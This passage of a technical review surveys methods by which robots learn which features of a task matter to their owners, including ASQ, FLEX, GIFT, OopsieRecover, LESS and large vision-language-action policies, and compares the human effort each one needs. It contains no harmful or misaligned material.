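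0.81 is the probability that the owner did not consistently control the distance, but an owner who doesn't care about the distance wouldn't control it either. ASQ can also miss neglected features, because variance can be low even when nobody was paying attention. If the laptop is far from every route during the demonstrations, its distance may hardly vary. An owner who absent-mindedly takes the same path over the keyboard every time also produces a low variance. In both cases, the robot would have no reason to ask.

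### Asking for demonstrations of one feature

After ASQ identifies a neglected feature, the robot names it, for instance with "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests a few more demonstrations that focus on it. The person answers by moving the arm, rather than in words as with the feature queries that Cakmak and Thomaz tested.

The robot should not treat the new demonstrations like the old ones. An owner who concentrates on the laptop may let the mug tilt, and the robot could conclude that tilt doesn't matter. ASQ therefore uses different values of β for the two sets:

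| Demonstrations | β for the neglected feature | β for the other features |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Low | High |
| New | High | Low |

The robot fits a single set of reward weights to the old and new demonstrations together. It learns about the laptop mainly from the new ones and about everything else mainly from the old ones.

This makes a wrong diagnosis harmful. Suppose the owner neglected the laptop but the robot asks about tilt. The robot then assigns a high β to the laptop in the original demonstrations, where the owner wasn't paying attention to it, and a low β in the new ones. It would treat the owner's inattention as evidence of indifference, and even a new demonstration that happened to avoid the laptop would do little to correct that mistake.

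In simulation, a robot arm carried coffee among several objects. It started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four relevant features, then received up to five more. When the demonstrations neglected one feature, ASQ learned a better reward than a method that asked about features at random, and did nearly as well as a version that was given the identity of the neglected feature. When they neglected two, ASQ still did better than the random method, by an amount that depended on which two were neglected. It also kept its advantage when four irrelevant features were added, which the language model was supposed to filter out.

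Neglecting a feature did not always make the learned reward much worse, so a robot that asked about every neglected feature would sometimes waste its owner's time. When the demonstrations neglected height above the table, the learned reward was already good, because paths that did well on the other three features tended to be low enough too.

These simulations favoured ASQ because the simulated people followed the same model that produced the reference distributions, either attending to a feature or ignoring it completely. Real people's attention can drift within a single movement. Features are also often correlated, but ASQ treats their variances as independent.

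### What happened when people gave the demonstrations

In the user study with a real robot arm, the researchers told 12 participants to keep a mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. The neglected feature was the distance to a person in one task and the distance to the laptop in another. Participants gave three demonstrations for each task under each of three conditions, in which the robot either named the neglected feature, first showed how it would currently move, or gave no guidance. The researchers added these demonstrations to a fixed initial set and measured how much the learned reward improved, on a normalised scale.

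| Condition | Average change in reward | Workload score | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |
| Robot shows its movement | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |

Naming the feature led to a significantly better reward than either alternative. The gain was small, at about 2 per cent of the scale, but the other two conditions made the reward slightly worse. Workload and preferences did not differ significantly between the conditions. Participants still had to guide the same arm through the same kind of movement, and their demonstrations took about as long in every condition.

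The difference in reward came largely from the weighting. The main comparison applied this weighting, with separate values of β, only when the robot had named the feature, because only then was there reason to assume what people were attending to. Without the weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as the others. When the weighting was applied in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant, although they still tended to favour explanations.

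The study therefore supports the combination of naming a feature and weighting the demonstrations accordingly, but it doesn't show that an explanation makes the demonstrations themselves more informative. Part of the weighting doesn't depend on an explanation, because a robot that has detected a neglected feature can assign it a low β in the original demonstrations whatever it tells the person next. A comparison that assigned this low β in every condition would show more clearly what the explanation adds.

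The explanation changed how people moved. Distance from the person, distance from the laptop, and the mug's height and tilt each varied more in tasks where the robot did not name that feature. This suggests that participants relaxed their control over features the robot hadn't mentioned, which is why unweighted learning did badly. Participants reported emphasising the neglected feature in 23 of 24 tasks after an explanation, but only other features in 9 of 24 after watching the robot move. This fits the point in *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* that a robot's behaviour rarely reveals the underlying reason for a failure.

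Even so, some people preferred to watch. One found it easier to make a small change to a path they had seen than to start from nothing. Others liked being told exactly where to focus. A robot could both show its movement and name the feature, but the study did not test this.

The wording of the explanation also caused a problem. Some participants took uncertainty about "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer than they had in the other conditions. Others kept the arm as far away as possible, so the average distance hardly changed, but the spread between participants more than doubled compared with no guidance. Merker and colleagues suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour. A robot could also ask how close is too close.

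The explanation always named the correct feature, because the researchers had chosen it. The study tested how people respond to a correct diagnosis, but not whether ASQ can reach one from their own demonstrations. Only the simulations tested the whole method, from detecting a neglected feature to learning a better reward.

Merker and colleagues also suggest asking whether an uncertain feature matters before requesting demonstrations of it. A feature query and its answer took about as long with the robot Simon as one demonstration took in this study. When the robot would otherwise request three demonstrations, asking first saves time on average if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the owner doesn't care about the feature.

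## Correcting the feature set after the robot gets it wrong

A robot can ask for help with a feature only if it has detected its own uncertainty. Often the owner notices the problem first, when the mug hits the table or coffee spills over the keyboard. The owner sees the failure but not the features that led to it, and researchers often can't identify them either. Andi Peng, a researcher on an early method for this problem, says in MIT EECS's *A faster way to teach a robot* that when robots fail, "we don't really know why".

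### Finding a change that would have prevented the failure

Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, imagine a robot that learned in a factory to fetch ceramic and metal mugs. Its new owner asks for a glass mug, and the robot crashes into the coffee table. The owner might blame the table, the mug's position or its material. The method has three steps:

1. **Diagnosis.** The owner demonstrates the right movement once. Software then edits the image of the scene, for instance by making the mug ceramic, and runs the robot's policy on each edited version. It looks for the smallest edit that makes the policy move as the owner did.
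2. **Feedback.** The owner compares the failure with the success in the edited scene and says whether the mug's material should matter.
3. **Adaptation.** If it shouldn't, the software copies the owner's demonstration with the mug in every material on its list, leaves the actions unchanged and trains the policy on the copies.

In the first step, the software minimises the number of changed properties under the condition that

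|a_t(edited) − a_t(owner)| < ε at every time step t,

where a_t is the action at time t and ε is a small tolerance. The second step is necessary because the edit shows only what the policy reacted to. An owner who thinks of glass vessels as cups, not mugs, wants the robot to leave them alone when asked for a mug. For this owner, the copies would teach the wrong lesson.

In a pilot study, five people tried to name the relevant properties without seeing an edited scene, and none did better than chance. Two named too many because they didn't know how the properties would affect the robot, and three named too few because they couldn't imagine other scenes. When the task was to put an object on a blue pan, for example, these three named the target's colour but not its shape, since the only target they had seen was a pan.

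The main study had 20 participants, who gave 240 answers about failures in two navigation games and a simulated tabletop task. They identified the property behind the failure significantly more often with an edited scene than without one. The gain was largest on the tabletop task, which had the most properties to choose from. When the property mattered to the task, participants said so 79 per cent of the time. In the other 21 per cent, the robot would have learned to ignore something relevant.

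The paper describes this as a comparison between groups, but it also says that people saw the edited scene after a first guess. If the same people answered twice, having a second try may explain part of the gain. A program supplied the demonstrations, so the study didn't test whether edits based on ordinary people's movements would be as clear. More accurate answers did lead to better policies after the same amount of training.

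The software needs a list of properties in advance and a way to edit them. Peng and colleagues searched by brute force, and with 29 shapes and 81 colours, a single tabletop object has 2,349 possible appearances. The search can find a property that the policy reacts to but should ignore, but if the policy has never reacted to laptops, the search can't reveal that a laptop should have mattered, because editing it doesn't change the robot's movement.

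### Letting the owner move the objects

The owner can also correct the robot by moving objects in the scene. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) replay the robot's movement unchanged while a person moves the objects until the movement becomes acceptable. Pulling the arm away from a laptop also takes it away from the cup beside the laptop and from the table's edge, so the correction could be about any of the three. Moving only the laptop leaves the arm's distances to the cup and the table's edge unchanged, so the edit must be about the laptop.

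The researchers used such edits as feature traces and compared them with ordinary traces of arm movement. When a cup was next to the laptop, none of their models could tell from arm movements which object to avoid. With edited scenes, a model that received each object's position relative to the gripper learned a feature close to the true one, but FERL's original network did not. The researchers made all the traces themselves in extended reality, where moving a laptop takes little effort, so it is unclear whether owners would choose to correct a robot this way.

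### Matching new objects by purpose

Both methods deal with objects present when the robot fails. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) is meant to prevent later failures on objects that were not in the robot's training. It keeps the learned reward but changes how the robot describes the new objects.

A language model, GPT-4o, first compares a person's demonstrations with default movements in the same scenes, such as the shortest path. ALGAE makes a similar comparison to name a feature, but GIFT uses it to infer a purpose, such as keeping liquids away from water-sensitive electronics. In a new scene, the model then matches each unfamiliar object to a training object with the same role, or marks it as a distractor. The robot scores a new trajectory τ′ as

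R̃(τ′) = R(f(τ′)),

where R is the old reward and f replaces the new objects' identities but keeps their positions. If f turns a phone into a laptop, the robot avoids carrying coffee over the phone without any retraining.

The right match depends on the owner's purpose. If the owner is packing for an art class, modelling clay is equivalent to a paintbrush, while a toothbrush is a distractor despite its similar name. If the owner wants only painting supplies, the clay is a distractor too.

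Amin and colleagues compared GIFT with three alternatives, which matched by appearance, by the wording of object descriptions, or by using a language model that wasn't given the purpose. They used 250 trajectory pairs per scene to measure the win rate, which is how often the reward favoured the trajectory the simulated person preferred.

| Task | Purpose | Improvement in win rate over next-best method |
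|---|---|---|
| Place a mug | Keep liquids away from water-sensitive objects | 7% |
| Sweep around a spill | Move paper items away from it | 7% |
| Pack a backpack | Art supplies, or reading material | 20% |
| Fill a drawer | Valuables, or electronics | 20% |

Gains were larger in tasks with two possible purposes, where common sense alone can't determine which objects belong together. The experiments used over 50 objects in total, split into training and test sets for each task, although the abstract mentions over 50 unseen objects. On a real robot arm, GIFT correctly favoured packing the clay and storing an iPhone.

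The robot received the names of all objects as text, so these tests leave out recognition errors. Matching is all or nothing, so a cheap calculator matched to a laptop gets the laptop's full protection, even if the owner is willing to risk the calculator. GIFT also does not ask when it is unsure of the purpose. If it wrongly infers that the owner is protecting expensive things, the robot will carry coffee over the calculator until somebody objects.

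### Adding, generalising and masking features

FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, starts from such objections. The owner types a remark, and a language model edits the robot's list of features in three operations:

- ADD proposes one missing feature, or none if the list already covers the remark.
- GENERALIZE works out the reason for the remark and broadens any feature that is too narrow for it.
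- MASK goes through the features one by one and gives each a 1 if the reward needs it and a 0 if it doesn't.

The language model also writes the code that computes each new feature. The robot then fits the weights to demonstrations, as before.

Suppose the robot has features for the distance to its goal and the distance to a wooden bowl, and the owner says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" ADD creates a feature for the distance to the laptop. GENERALIZE identifies the reason, that liquid damages electronics, and broadens the new feature to the distance to electronic devices. MASK drops the distance to the bowl and keeps the other two features. The robot will now also avoid a phone and disregard the bowl, though the owner mentioned neither.

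Missing features must be added before GENERALIZE runs, because it can broaden only features already on the list. MASK works best on the finished list. Suppose the robot has a laptop feature but the desk holds only a phone. If MASK ran first, it might discard the laptop feature as irrelevant, and GENERALIZE would have nothing to broaden.

Broadening a feature can make it cover too much. In the simulated scenes, the laptop and the phone are both labeled "metal" and "electronic". A feature for metal objects would cover both devices, but it would also make the robot swerve around a steel spoon. The prompt therefore restricts the language model to properties connected with the owner's reason, and to labels already in the scene description. A robot without the label "electronic" couldn't broaden the feature to electronic objects.

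Because the sample code in the prompts averages closeness over all matching objects, a robot using the same weight would also be less careful around each device as the owner bought more of them. If the robot passes near a laptop on a desk with no other device, the feature takes its full value, but adding a phone at the far end of the desk halves it. Adding up the values instead of averaging them would avoid this.

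### Seven ways to be wrong

The researchers tested FLEX on a 9-by-9 grid, in seven scenarios that covered every combination of the three operations. In one kitchen example, the robot starts with the distances to its goal and to a fridge, and the owner warns it not to burn itself on the stove. The robot has to add the stove, broaden it to all heat sources and drop the fridge.

The table shows normalised rewards, where 1 is the best possible. In the second column, a language model listed every feature that might matter and then masked the irrelevant ones. In the third, it rewrote the list without separate operations.

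| Edits needed | Long list, then mask | Free rewriting | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADD | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| GENERALIZE | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| MASK | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| ADD and GENERALIZE | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| ADD and MASK | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| MASK and GENERALIZE | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

ALGAE, the method from Peng and colleagues that only adds features, did well when a feature was missing but worse when the feature set needed other edits. Free rewriting could in principle make any edit, but its results were erratic. FLEX was dependable, apparently because it divided the work into fixed steps.

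The individual steps still produced errors. Over 105 separate trials of each step, ADD gave the wrong result 8.6 per cent of the time, GENERALIZE 5.7 per cent and MASK 3.8 per cent. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would lead to at least one wrong edit. The rewards stayed high anyway, perhaps because an unnecessary feature does little harm when the demonstrations give it a small weight.

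### Five corrections in a row

Owners correct a robot repeatedly, and the desk changes in between. To imitate this, the researchers built sequences of five scenes for a simulated arm, in which each correction starts from the feature list left by the previous one. In the coffee sequence, the owner wants to protect all electronics:

| Stage | On the desk | Owner's remark | Edit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
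| 1 | Bowl | Go near the bowl (the owner's mistake) | ADD the bowl |
| 2 | Bowl and laptop | Don't spill on the laptop | ADD the laptop |
| 3 | Bowl overlapping laptop | Ignore the bowl | MASK the bowl |
| 4 | Phone overlapping laptop | Approval | None apparent |
| 5 | Phone alone | Don't spill on the phone either | GENERALIZE the laptop to electronics |

At stage 4, a robot whose feature set covers only laptops still moves correctly, because a detour around the laptop also avoids the phone, so the owner has no reason to complain. The fault appears only when someone removes the laptop. Similarly, a robot that avoids the table's edge looks right until the laptop moves.

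The other two sequences involved a lit candle near flammable objects and a bowling ball near fragile ones. After each correction, the researchers tested the current feature list on all five stages to see whether it still worked in earlier scenes and would work in later ones. FLEX learned the true reward after one or two corrections and maintained its performance. GENERALIZE runs after every remark, so it can broaden the laptop feature as soon as the owner mentions laptops, without waiting for stage 5.

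The other methods needed more corrections and got worse as corrections accumulated. They added irrelevant features, left old features too narrow and fitted the latest scene in ways that worsened their fit to the others. A method that only adds features can never undo the mistaken remark about the bowl.

### How people rated the corrections

Twelve people, five of them with little or no experience of robots, then typed their own corrections. Each person used FLEX, ALGAE and the method that masks a long list, with a different task for each method and five corrections per task. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for doing the task as they wanted (p = 0.035), understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). They rated FLEX significantly higher than the masking method only for understanding their intent (p = 0.031), though the difference in avoiding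 unintended changes was not quite significant (p = 0.074). FLEX also had the highest average ratings for ease of use and collaboration, but those differences were not significant.

The participants had an easier job than a robot's owner would. The researchers told them which preference to teach and let them replay the ideal movement next to the robot's current one. The participants also watched a simulated arm, because some of the other methods produced erratic movements that would have been unsafe on a real one. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with experts' demonstrations on a physical arm, and FLEX learned the right reward by the end of the sequence. This shows that FLEX can handle imprecise wording, but nobody has yet used it to correct a physical robot and watched the robot respond.

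FLEX also relies on the language model to guess why the owner made a remark, so it has trouble with unusual preferences. If an owner says "keep away from my laptop" only because its fan is noisy, the model would guess that the owner is worried about spills, and the robot would also avoid phones.

FLEX also doesn't handle requests about amounts. If the owner says "stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX finds the laptop already on its list and changes nothing, since the laptop's weight depends on demonstrations alone. People do make such requests when they correct a robot in their own words. For example, participants in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) asked a robot to grasp a cup "a little bit more to the left". QuickLAP, the driving system described earlier, converts remarks into changes of weight, so a robot could use both methods.

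### Keeping earlier lessons

When the robot runs on a large neural network instead of a feature list, it can be corrected with further training, but this can erase what it learned before. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, taught the π0.5 model five tasks on a real arm, one after another. It then averaged 31.4 out of 100 across the tasks, compared with 86.9 when it learned each task separately. Mixing some old demonstrations into each round of training raised the average to 97.2.

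*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulation. Large pretrained models forgot little even when training included only 2 per cent of the old data, but forgot a lot when it included none. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), models forgot little when they learned new tasks by reinforcement learning, and much more when they copied demonstrations. All three studies concern new tasks, for which the robot gets far more data than the few corrections an owner would give.

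FLEX is partly protected against forgetting because every prompt includes the owner's earlier remarks and a feature stays on the list until MASK removes it. But one wrong decision by MASK can delete a lesson completely, whereas a network that seems to have forgotten a task can often recover it with a little retraining.

Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieRecover*, avoid the problem by never changing the network. A person takes control when the robot is about to fail, finishes the movement and describes what was wrong. A vision-language model turns this into a cost that applies only in the relevant situation:

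C = gate × (correction + λ · task).

For example, the gate is 1 when a mug approaches the tray of a coffee machine and 0 otherwise. The correction term penalises closeness to the machine's side, and the task term, weighted by λ, rewards progress. When the cost rises too high, the network generates several possible movements and the robot picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

On the coffee machine task, this method reached 84 per cent success after eight corrections, and its success rate did not fall with up to 30. Across three simulated tasks, fine-tuning the network on the same corrections helped in the original scenes but not in new ones. On a real arm, the method completed 61.0 per cent of the task stages on average, compared with 35.1 per cent for the next-best method. The simulated results somewhat overstate the method's performance because the robot used the simulator's own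 physics to predict the outcome of each movement.

The robot sets its alarm level to the lowest cost it recorded just before any takeover while the gate was active, so one nervous intervention makes it more cautious from then on. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, studied 876 corrections from 120 people and found that the robot's behaviour before an intervention helps predict when people will step in. But whether people step in doesn't always match whether the robot is failing.

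Correction is harder in a household, where several people may correct the same robot and one of them may later move out. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, simulated this with scripted users. When users took over control completely, retraining on the other users' sessions in their original order removed one person's influence. When users only nudged the robot, no method fully removed it. If a nudge moves the robot's action 30 per cent of the way towards what the user wants, the recorded correction is still 70 per cent the robot's own action, including whatever the departed user had taught it.

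A feature list could make this easier, since the robot could record who asked for each feature. But if one person mentioned the laptop and another the phone, GENERALIZE may have merged their requests into a single feature for electronics. If one of those requests no longer applied, deleting the feature would also remove the other person's preference. The robot would therefore have to keep the original remarks and rebuild the list from the ones that still apply.

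## Whether features should be taught before the task

Every method described so far needs a person to answer questions, guide a robot arm or type corrections. Developers of large robot policies hope to avoid most of this work by training one network on data from many robots, homes and videos of people. They expect the network to learn the features that matter without anyone naming them.

### The argument from scale

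No designer can list everything people care about in a home, but people's behavior reveals much of it. Most people hold full mugs upright and keep them away from electronics. A network can predict these movements more accurately if it represents the mug's tilt and its distance from a laptop, so training on data from thousands of homes should produce those features. On this view, a robot that fails in a new layout was trained on too few layouts.

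Some tasks also have features that nobody can state. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* describes a humanoid robot that folds towels without explicit representations of objects, which the company considers brittle for things that change shape. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, note that the look of a cleanly folded T-shirt is hard to put into words. This is a good argument against lists of named features, but a weaker one against asking people about the representation in other ways, because an owner who can't define a neat fold can still say which two of three folded shirts look most alike.

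The evidence that large policies work in unfamiliar homes has become much stronger since 2025. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested their model in three real homes that were not in its training data, on chores such as putting dishes in the sink. In mock homes, they also varied the number of places in the training data from 3 to 104, while keeping the number of distinct examples the same. Performance generally rose with the number of places, and with 104, the model did about as well as one trained on the test homes.

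Only about 400 hours of the data came from mobile robots in homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from other sources, such as other kinds of robot and the web. Without these sources the robot did much worse, even when its training included the test homes.

Figure ran a larger trial in September 2026. Its robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed, tasks they had practised elsewhere, and only a fully completed task counted. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's Helix 2.5 model completed 56 per cent of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9 per cent for a model without pretraining on human behaviour. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (爱范儿, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the count as 237 successes in 420 trials and says the evaluation was blind.

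The weaker model in the jump from 9 to 56 per cent started from random weights, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, another Chinese report. The comparison therefore shows that pretraining on human behaviour beats no pretraining, but not that it beats the image and text pretraining that most vision-language-action models (VLAs) receive.

Both trials scored completed chores. Figure counted any safety intervention as a failure, but otherwise neither score depended on whether the robot moved the way a particular resident would have liked. π0.5 also failed most of the swapped-object tests described earlier. More varied data may fix some of those failures. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 additional simulated trajectories, and it scored 79.6 per cent across their altered tasks. But the same software generated both the altered tasks and the training data, so the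 result is weak evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar kinds of change.

### Learning from videos of people

Videos of people are easier to collect than robot demonstrations. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey of research on first-person video, describes a trend towards robots learning manipulation mainly from human data, with a small amount of robot data added. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, robots learned to navigate cluttered rooms from human video alone.

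For manipulation, the benefit depends on what the robot has already learned. For *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) recorded three to five hours of video per task from cameras worn on people's heads and wrists. They fine-tuned π0.5 on equal parts of this video and robot data from the most similar task. Each test involved something that appeared only in the human video.

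| Task | New in the human video | Score with robot data only | Score with human video added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | The home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | The home | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Put eggs in cartons | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The researchers repeated the tests with less varied robot pretraining. The human video brought no benefit when there was no robot pretraining or when it had a quarter of the full variety. The gains grew with more variety, and the network's internal vectors for human and robot data began to overlap.

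Adding human video does not improve every part of a movement. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from 1 to 100 per cent of about 1,850 hours. On recordings from a real robot, the error in predicted wrist position fell by about a fifth. The errors for fingertips and wrist rotation, which keeps a mug level, did not fall consistently. In simulated kitchens, success rose from 38.3 to 43.8 per cent for a vision-language-action model and from 39.6 to 45.4 per cent for a model that also predicts video. Each rate comes from 240 trials, so the gains are 13 and 14 more successes, and either could be due to chance.

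When Yuan and colleagues replaced the mixed video with a similar amount from one source, the wrist-position error was 2.8 to 5.7 times as high. Error also rose when they shortened detailed captions to one verb and one noun.

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Human-to-Robot Transfer via Bridging Representation and Action Space in VLAs*, found that simply mixing in human demonstrations could worsen a robot's performance. On a humanoid with five-fingered hands, doing so lowered the score for handling new objects from 12.0 to 8.0 out of 100, and the robot scored 0 on new skills. Their own method scored 51.8 on new objects and 62.7 on new skills. It trains the network's features to predict wrist and fingertip positions for both human and robotic hands, and gives both kinds of movement a shared code.

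Like the "alignment" in *HARP-VLA*, this does not aim to capture what a user cares about. If one video shows a person carrying coffee over a laptop and another shows a robot doing the same, well-matched human and robot features give the two videos similar vectors, whether or not the laptop's owner minds. The hand positions in Park and colleagues' method contain no information about the laptop.

### What more data leaves open

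In the egg-sorting task, the robot data included packing eggs but never sorting them. Policies fine-tuned only on this data placed the eggs at random, however varied their pretraining. Adding five hours of data from people sorting eggs by colour solved much of the problem. The network needed data that contained the rule, but nobody had to name colour as a feature, so supporters of either approach could cite this result.

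If a laptop always stands at the table's edge in the training data, the robot may confuse the laptop with the edge. In a large enough dataset, laptops will stand in many places, and this confusion should disappear. But even a large dataset may not include a rare preference, such as keeping coffee away from a stack of old letters.

People also differ in which features matter to them. Suppose 70 per cent of the people in a dataset steer around laptops and 30 per cent don't. A policy that reproduces these proportions will carry coffee over a laptop on 30 per cent of its trips, including in the homes of owners who mind. Doubling the data won't change that. If the policy always takes the majority's route, it will make needless detours for owners who don't mind. To suit everyone, it needs some input that indicates which kind of owner it is working for.

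A written instruction could provide this input, but only if the training data link such instructions to behaviour. Black and colleagues acknowledge that π0.5 processes relatively simple prompts, and they suggest training on more detailed annotations, written by people or generated artificially, to handle more complex preferences.

Taught features also let owners check a map of the learned values and reuse a feature with new weights, and large policies allow neither. The π0.7 model has about five billion parameters and no such map, and a large policy usually needs new data for each new use. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) says that general models substantially reduce the data needed to adapt a robot, but the company's customers still upload data and fine-tune the model for their applications.

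### Can people say what matters to them?

Asking about features is useful only if people know what affects their choices, and psychologists have long questioned whether they do. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

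Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using shared ideas about what is plausible, rather than by observing their own thinking. An owner might likewise name the laptop because it would matter to any sensible person. A language model trained on text would probably name the laptop too, so its agreement with the owner is weaker confirmation than it seems.

Other studies compared the weights people say they give to cues with weights fitted to their judgments, much as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) fits θ to demonstrations. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed this work in 1971 and concluded that people overestimate the importance of minor cues and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones. If this holds for robot owners, they will tend to name too many features and weight them too evenly.

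Later researchers defended self-reports. Smith and Miller (1978) objected that participants in such experiments could hardly detect an influence that appears only when researchers compare many people. Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people report more accurately on what they are attending to at the moment than on the causes of past behaviour. Reilly and Doherty (1989) found that people could often recognise their own set of weights among other people's, even though the weights people stated had seemed to show little insight. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people's descriptions of how they had weighed several attributes were more accurate than the older literature would suggest.

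These results suggest that a robot should ask whether a feature matters and fit its weight from behaviour. Much of the research on features already takes this approach, though for other reasons. The results also suggest that the robot should ask soon after a correction, while the owner still remembers what prompted it, and offer examples to recognise instead of an open-ended question.

The robot studies hardly test self-knowledge. In most of them, the researchers told participants which features to teach or which preference to have. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues came closer by letting people teach their own rules, but they did not measure whether those rules matched how the participants would behave in a real kitchen.

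### How known features change the reading of a demonstration

If people supply good features, the robot can interpret their later demonstrations more accurately. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) showed this in *LESS is More*, which corrects a flaw in the noisily rational model.

Suppose the robot considers four routes past the laptop, all with equal reward. One goes left, and three nearly identical ones go right. The noisily rational model gives each route a 25 per cent probability, so it predicts that people will go right 75 per cent of the time. With 30 near-copies on the right, the prediction would be 97 per cent. But the number of copies depends on how the robot generates its options, not on the person.

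LESS divides each route's share by the number of similar routes:

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) / Σ s(τ, τ′),

where the sum runs over all routes τ′, including τ itself. The similarity s is 1 for routes with the same feature values and falls towards 0 as the values diverge. The sum is 1 for the left route and about 3 for each route on the right, so the model now gives each side a probability of 50 per cent.

This affects what the robot learns when the owner goes left. The owner may have no preference, or may value the left route at one extra unit of reward. Under the ordinary model, the probability of going left is 0.25 without a preference and 0.48 with one, so seeing the owner go left multiplies the odds of a preference by 1.9. With LESS, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.73, and the odds rise by a factor of 1.5. The ordinary model therefore overstates how strongly the choice indicates a preference.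 LESS also explained people's choices better than the ordinary model in a user study, and inferred rewards more accurately in small simulated environments.

The correction depends on having the right features, because the robot uses them to measure similarity. If it has no feature that separates left from right, it treats all four routes as copies and the original 75 per cent returns. An irrelevant feature can have the same effect. If the three routes on the right differ in their distance to a lamp, and the robot has a feature for that distance, it no longer counts them as similar.

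Correlated features distort both the similarity and the weights. Suppose the robot has one feature for nearness to the laptop and another for nearness to its charger, which always lies beside it. Routes that differ in one also differ in the other, so the robot counts the same difference twice. When it fits the weights by Ziebart's method, starting from zero, it splits the penalty between the two features. If the owner then moves the charger to another room, only half of the penalty around the laptop remains. In their 2024 review, Bobu and colleagues recommend selecting a subset of features to avoid such problems, and asking the owner is one way to do that.

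### Comparing the human effort

Bobu and colleagues expect asking about the representation first to reduce the total supervision, because a representation has fewer dimensions than the task and several tasks can share it. The times reported for each approach vary widely.

| Source | What people provide | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Cakmak and Thomaz | One answer about a feature | 17 seconds |
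| Forsey-Smerek and colleagues | 50 answers about one feature in context | 5 minutes |
| Bobu and colleagues (2021) | 500 yes-or-no labels for one relation | 10 minutes |
| Tian and colleagues | 200 rankings for one task on a real robot | 1 day |
| Kareer and colleagues | Human video of one task | 3 to 5 hours |
| Black and colleagues | Mobile-robot data from homes | 400 hours |
| Yuan and colleagues | Human video from many sources | 1,850 hours |

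The table can't show which approach is more efficient because its rows describe different amounts of learning. Seventeen seconds provides one fact about a feature that the robot can already compute, such as that the laptop matters. That fact alone doesn't enable the robot to pick up a mug. The 400 hours helped teach a robot to clean kitchens and bedrooms.

Training on large datasets also moves the effort away from the robot's owner, though it doesn't eliminate it. Owners answer feature queries, while companies pay for most of the large datasets. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports that Figure plans to spend a billion dollars over a year paying people to film their chores. Figure's dataset grows by about 35 minutes of human experience per second, according to 腾讯科技, equivalent to 2,100 people recording at the same time.

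A company can collect data once and use it for many customers. If it sells 10,000 robots, 400 hours of data comes to 2.4 minutes per robot, while asking each owner five minutes of questions would take more than 800 hours in total. For anything that nearly all owners want, such as keeping a full mug upright, collecting data once takes less time. One group of people could likewise teach every robot the function that computes distance to a laptop. An owner's time is better spent on what differs between people, such as whether they mind coffee near the laptop.

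Few of the existing experiments compare the approaches fairly. In the tests of Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL) against deep IRL, the deep IRL network started from scratch. Masked IRL's savings in demonstrations likewise come from a comparison with a network trained on the same small set of robot data. These results show that information about features helps when data are scarce, but not that it would help as much if the robot started with a policy like π0.5.

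The small size of the studies is another limit. Most used a tabletop arm, many relied on simulated users, and the user studies typically had about 12 participants. If a method works for 10 of 12 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 52 to 98 per cent. The trials of large policies took place in more realistic settings, but the companies that built the policies ran the trials, which measured performance on chores rather than personal preferences.

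A fair test would give every owner the same pretrained policy and the same amount of time. Some owners would spend that time giving ordinary demonstrations for fine-tuning, and others would spend it naming and teaching features. Owners in both groups would bring their own preferences, and the researchers would rearrange the room afterward.

### Steering a large policy with features

The two approaches can also work together. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on demonstrations of mixed quality, including failures. Ordinary training on such data would average good and bad ways of doing a task. To prevent this, the team labelled each recording with its speed, and human annotators added a quality score from 1 to 5 and marked any mistakes. When the robot is working, its prompt can specify high speed, top quality and no mistakes.

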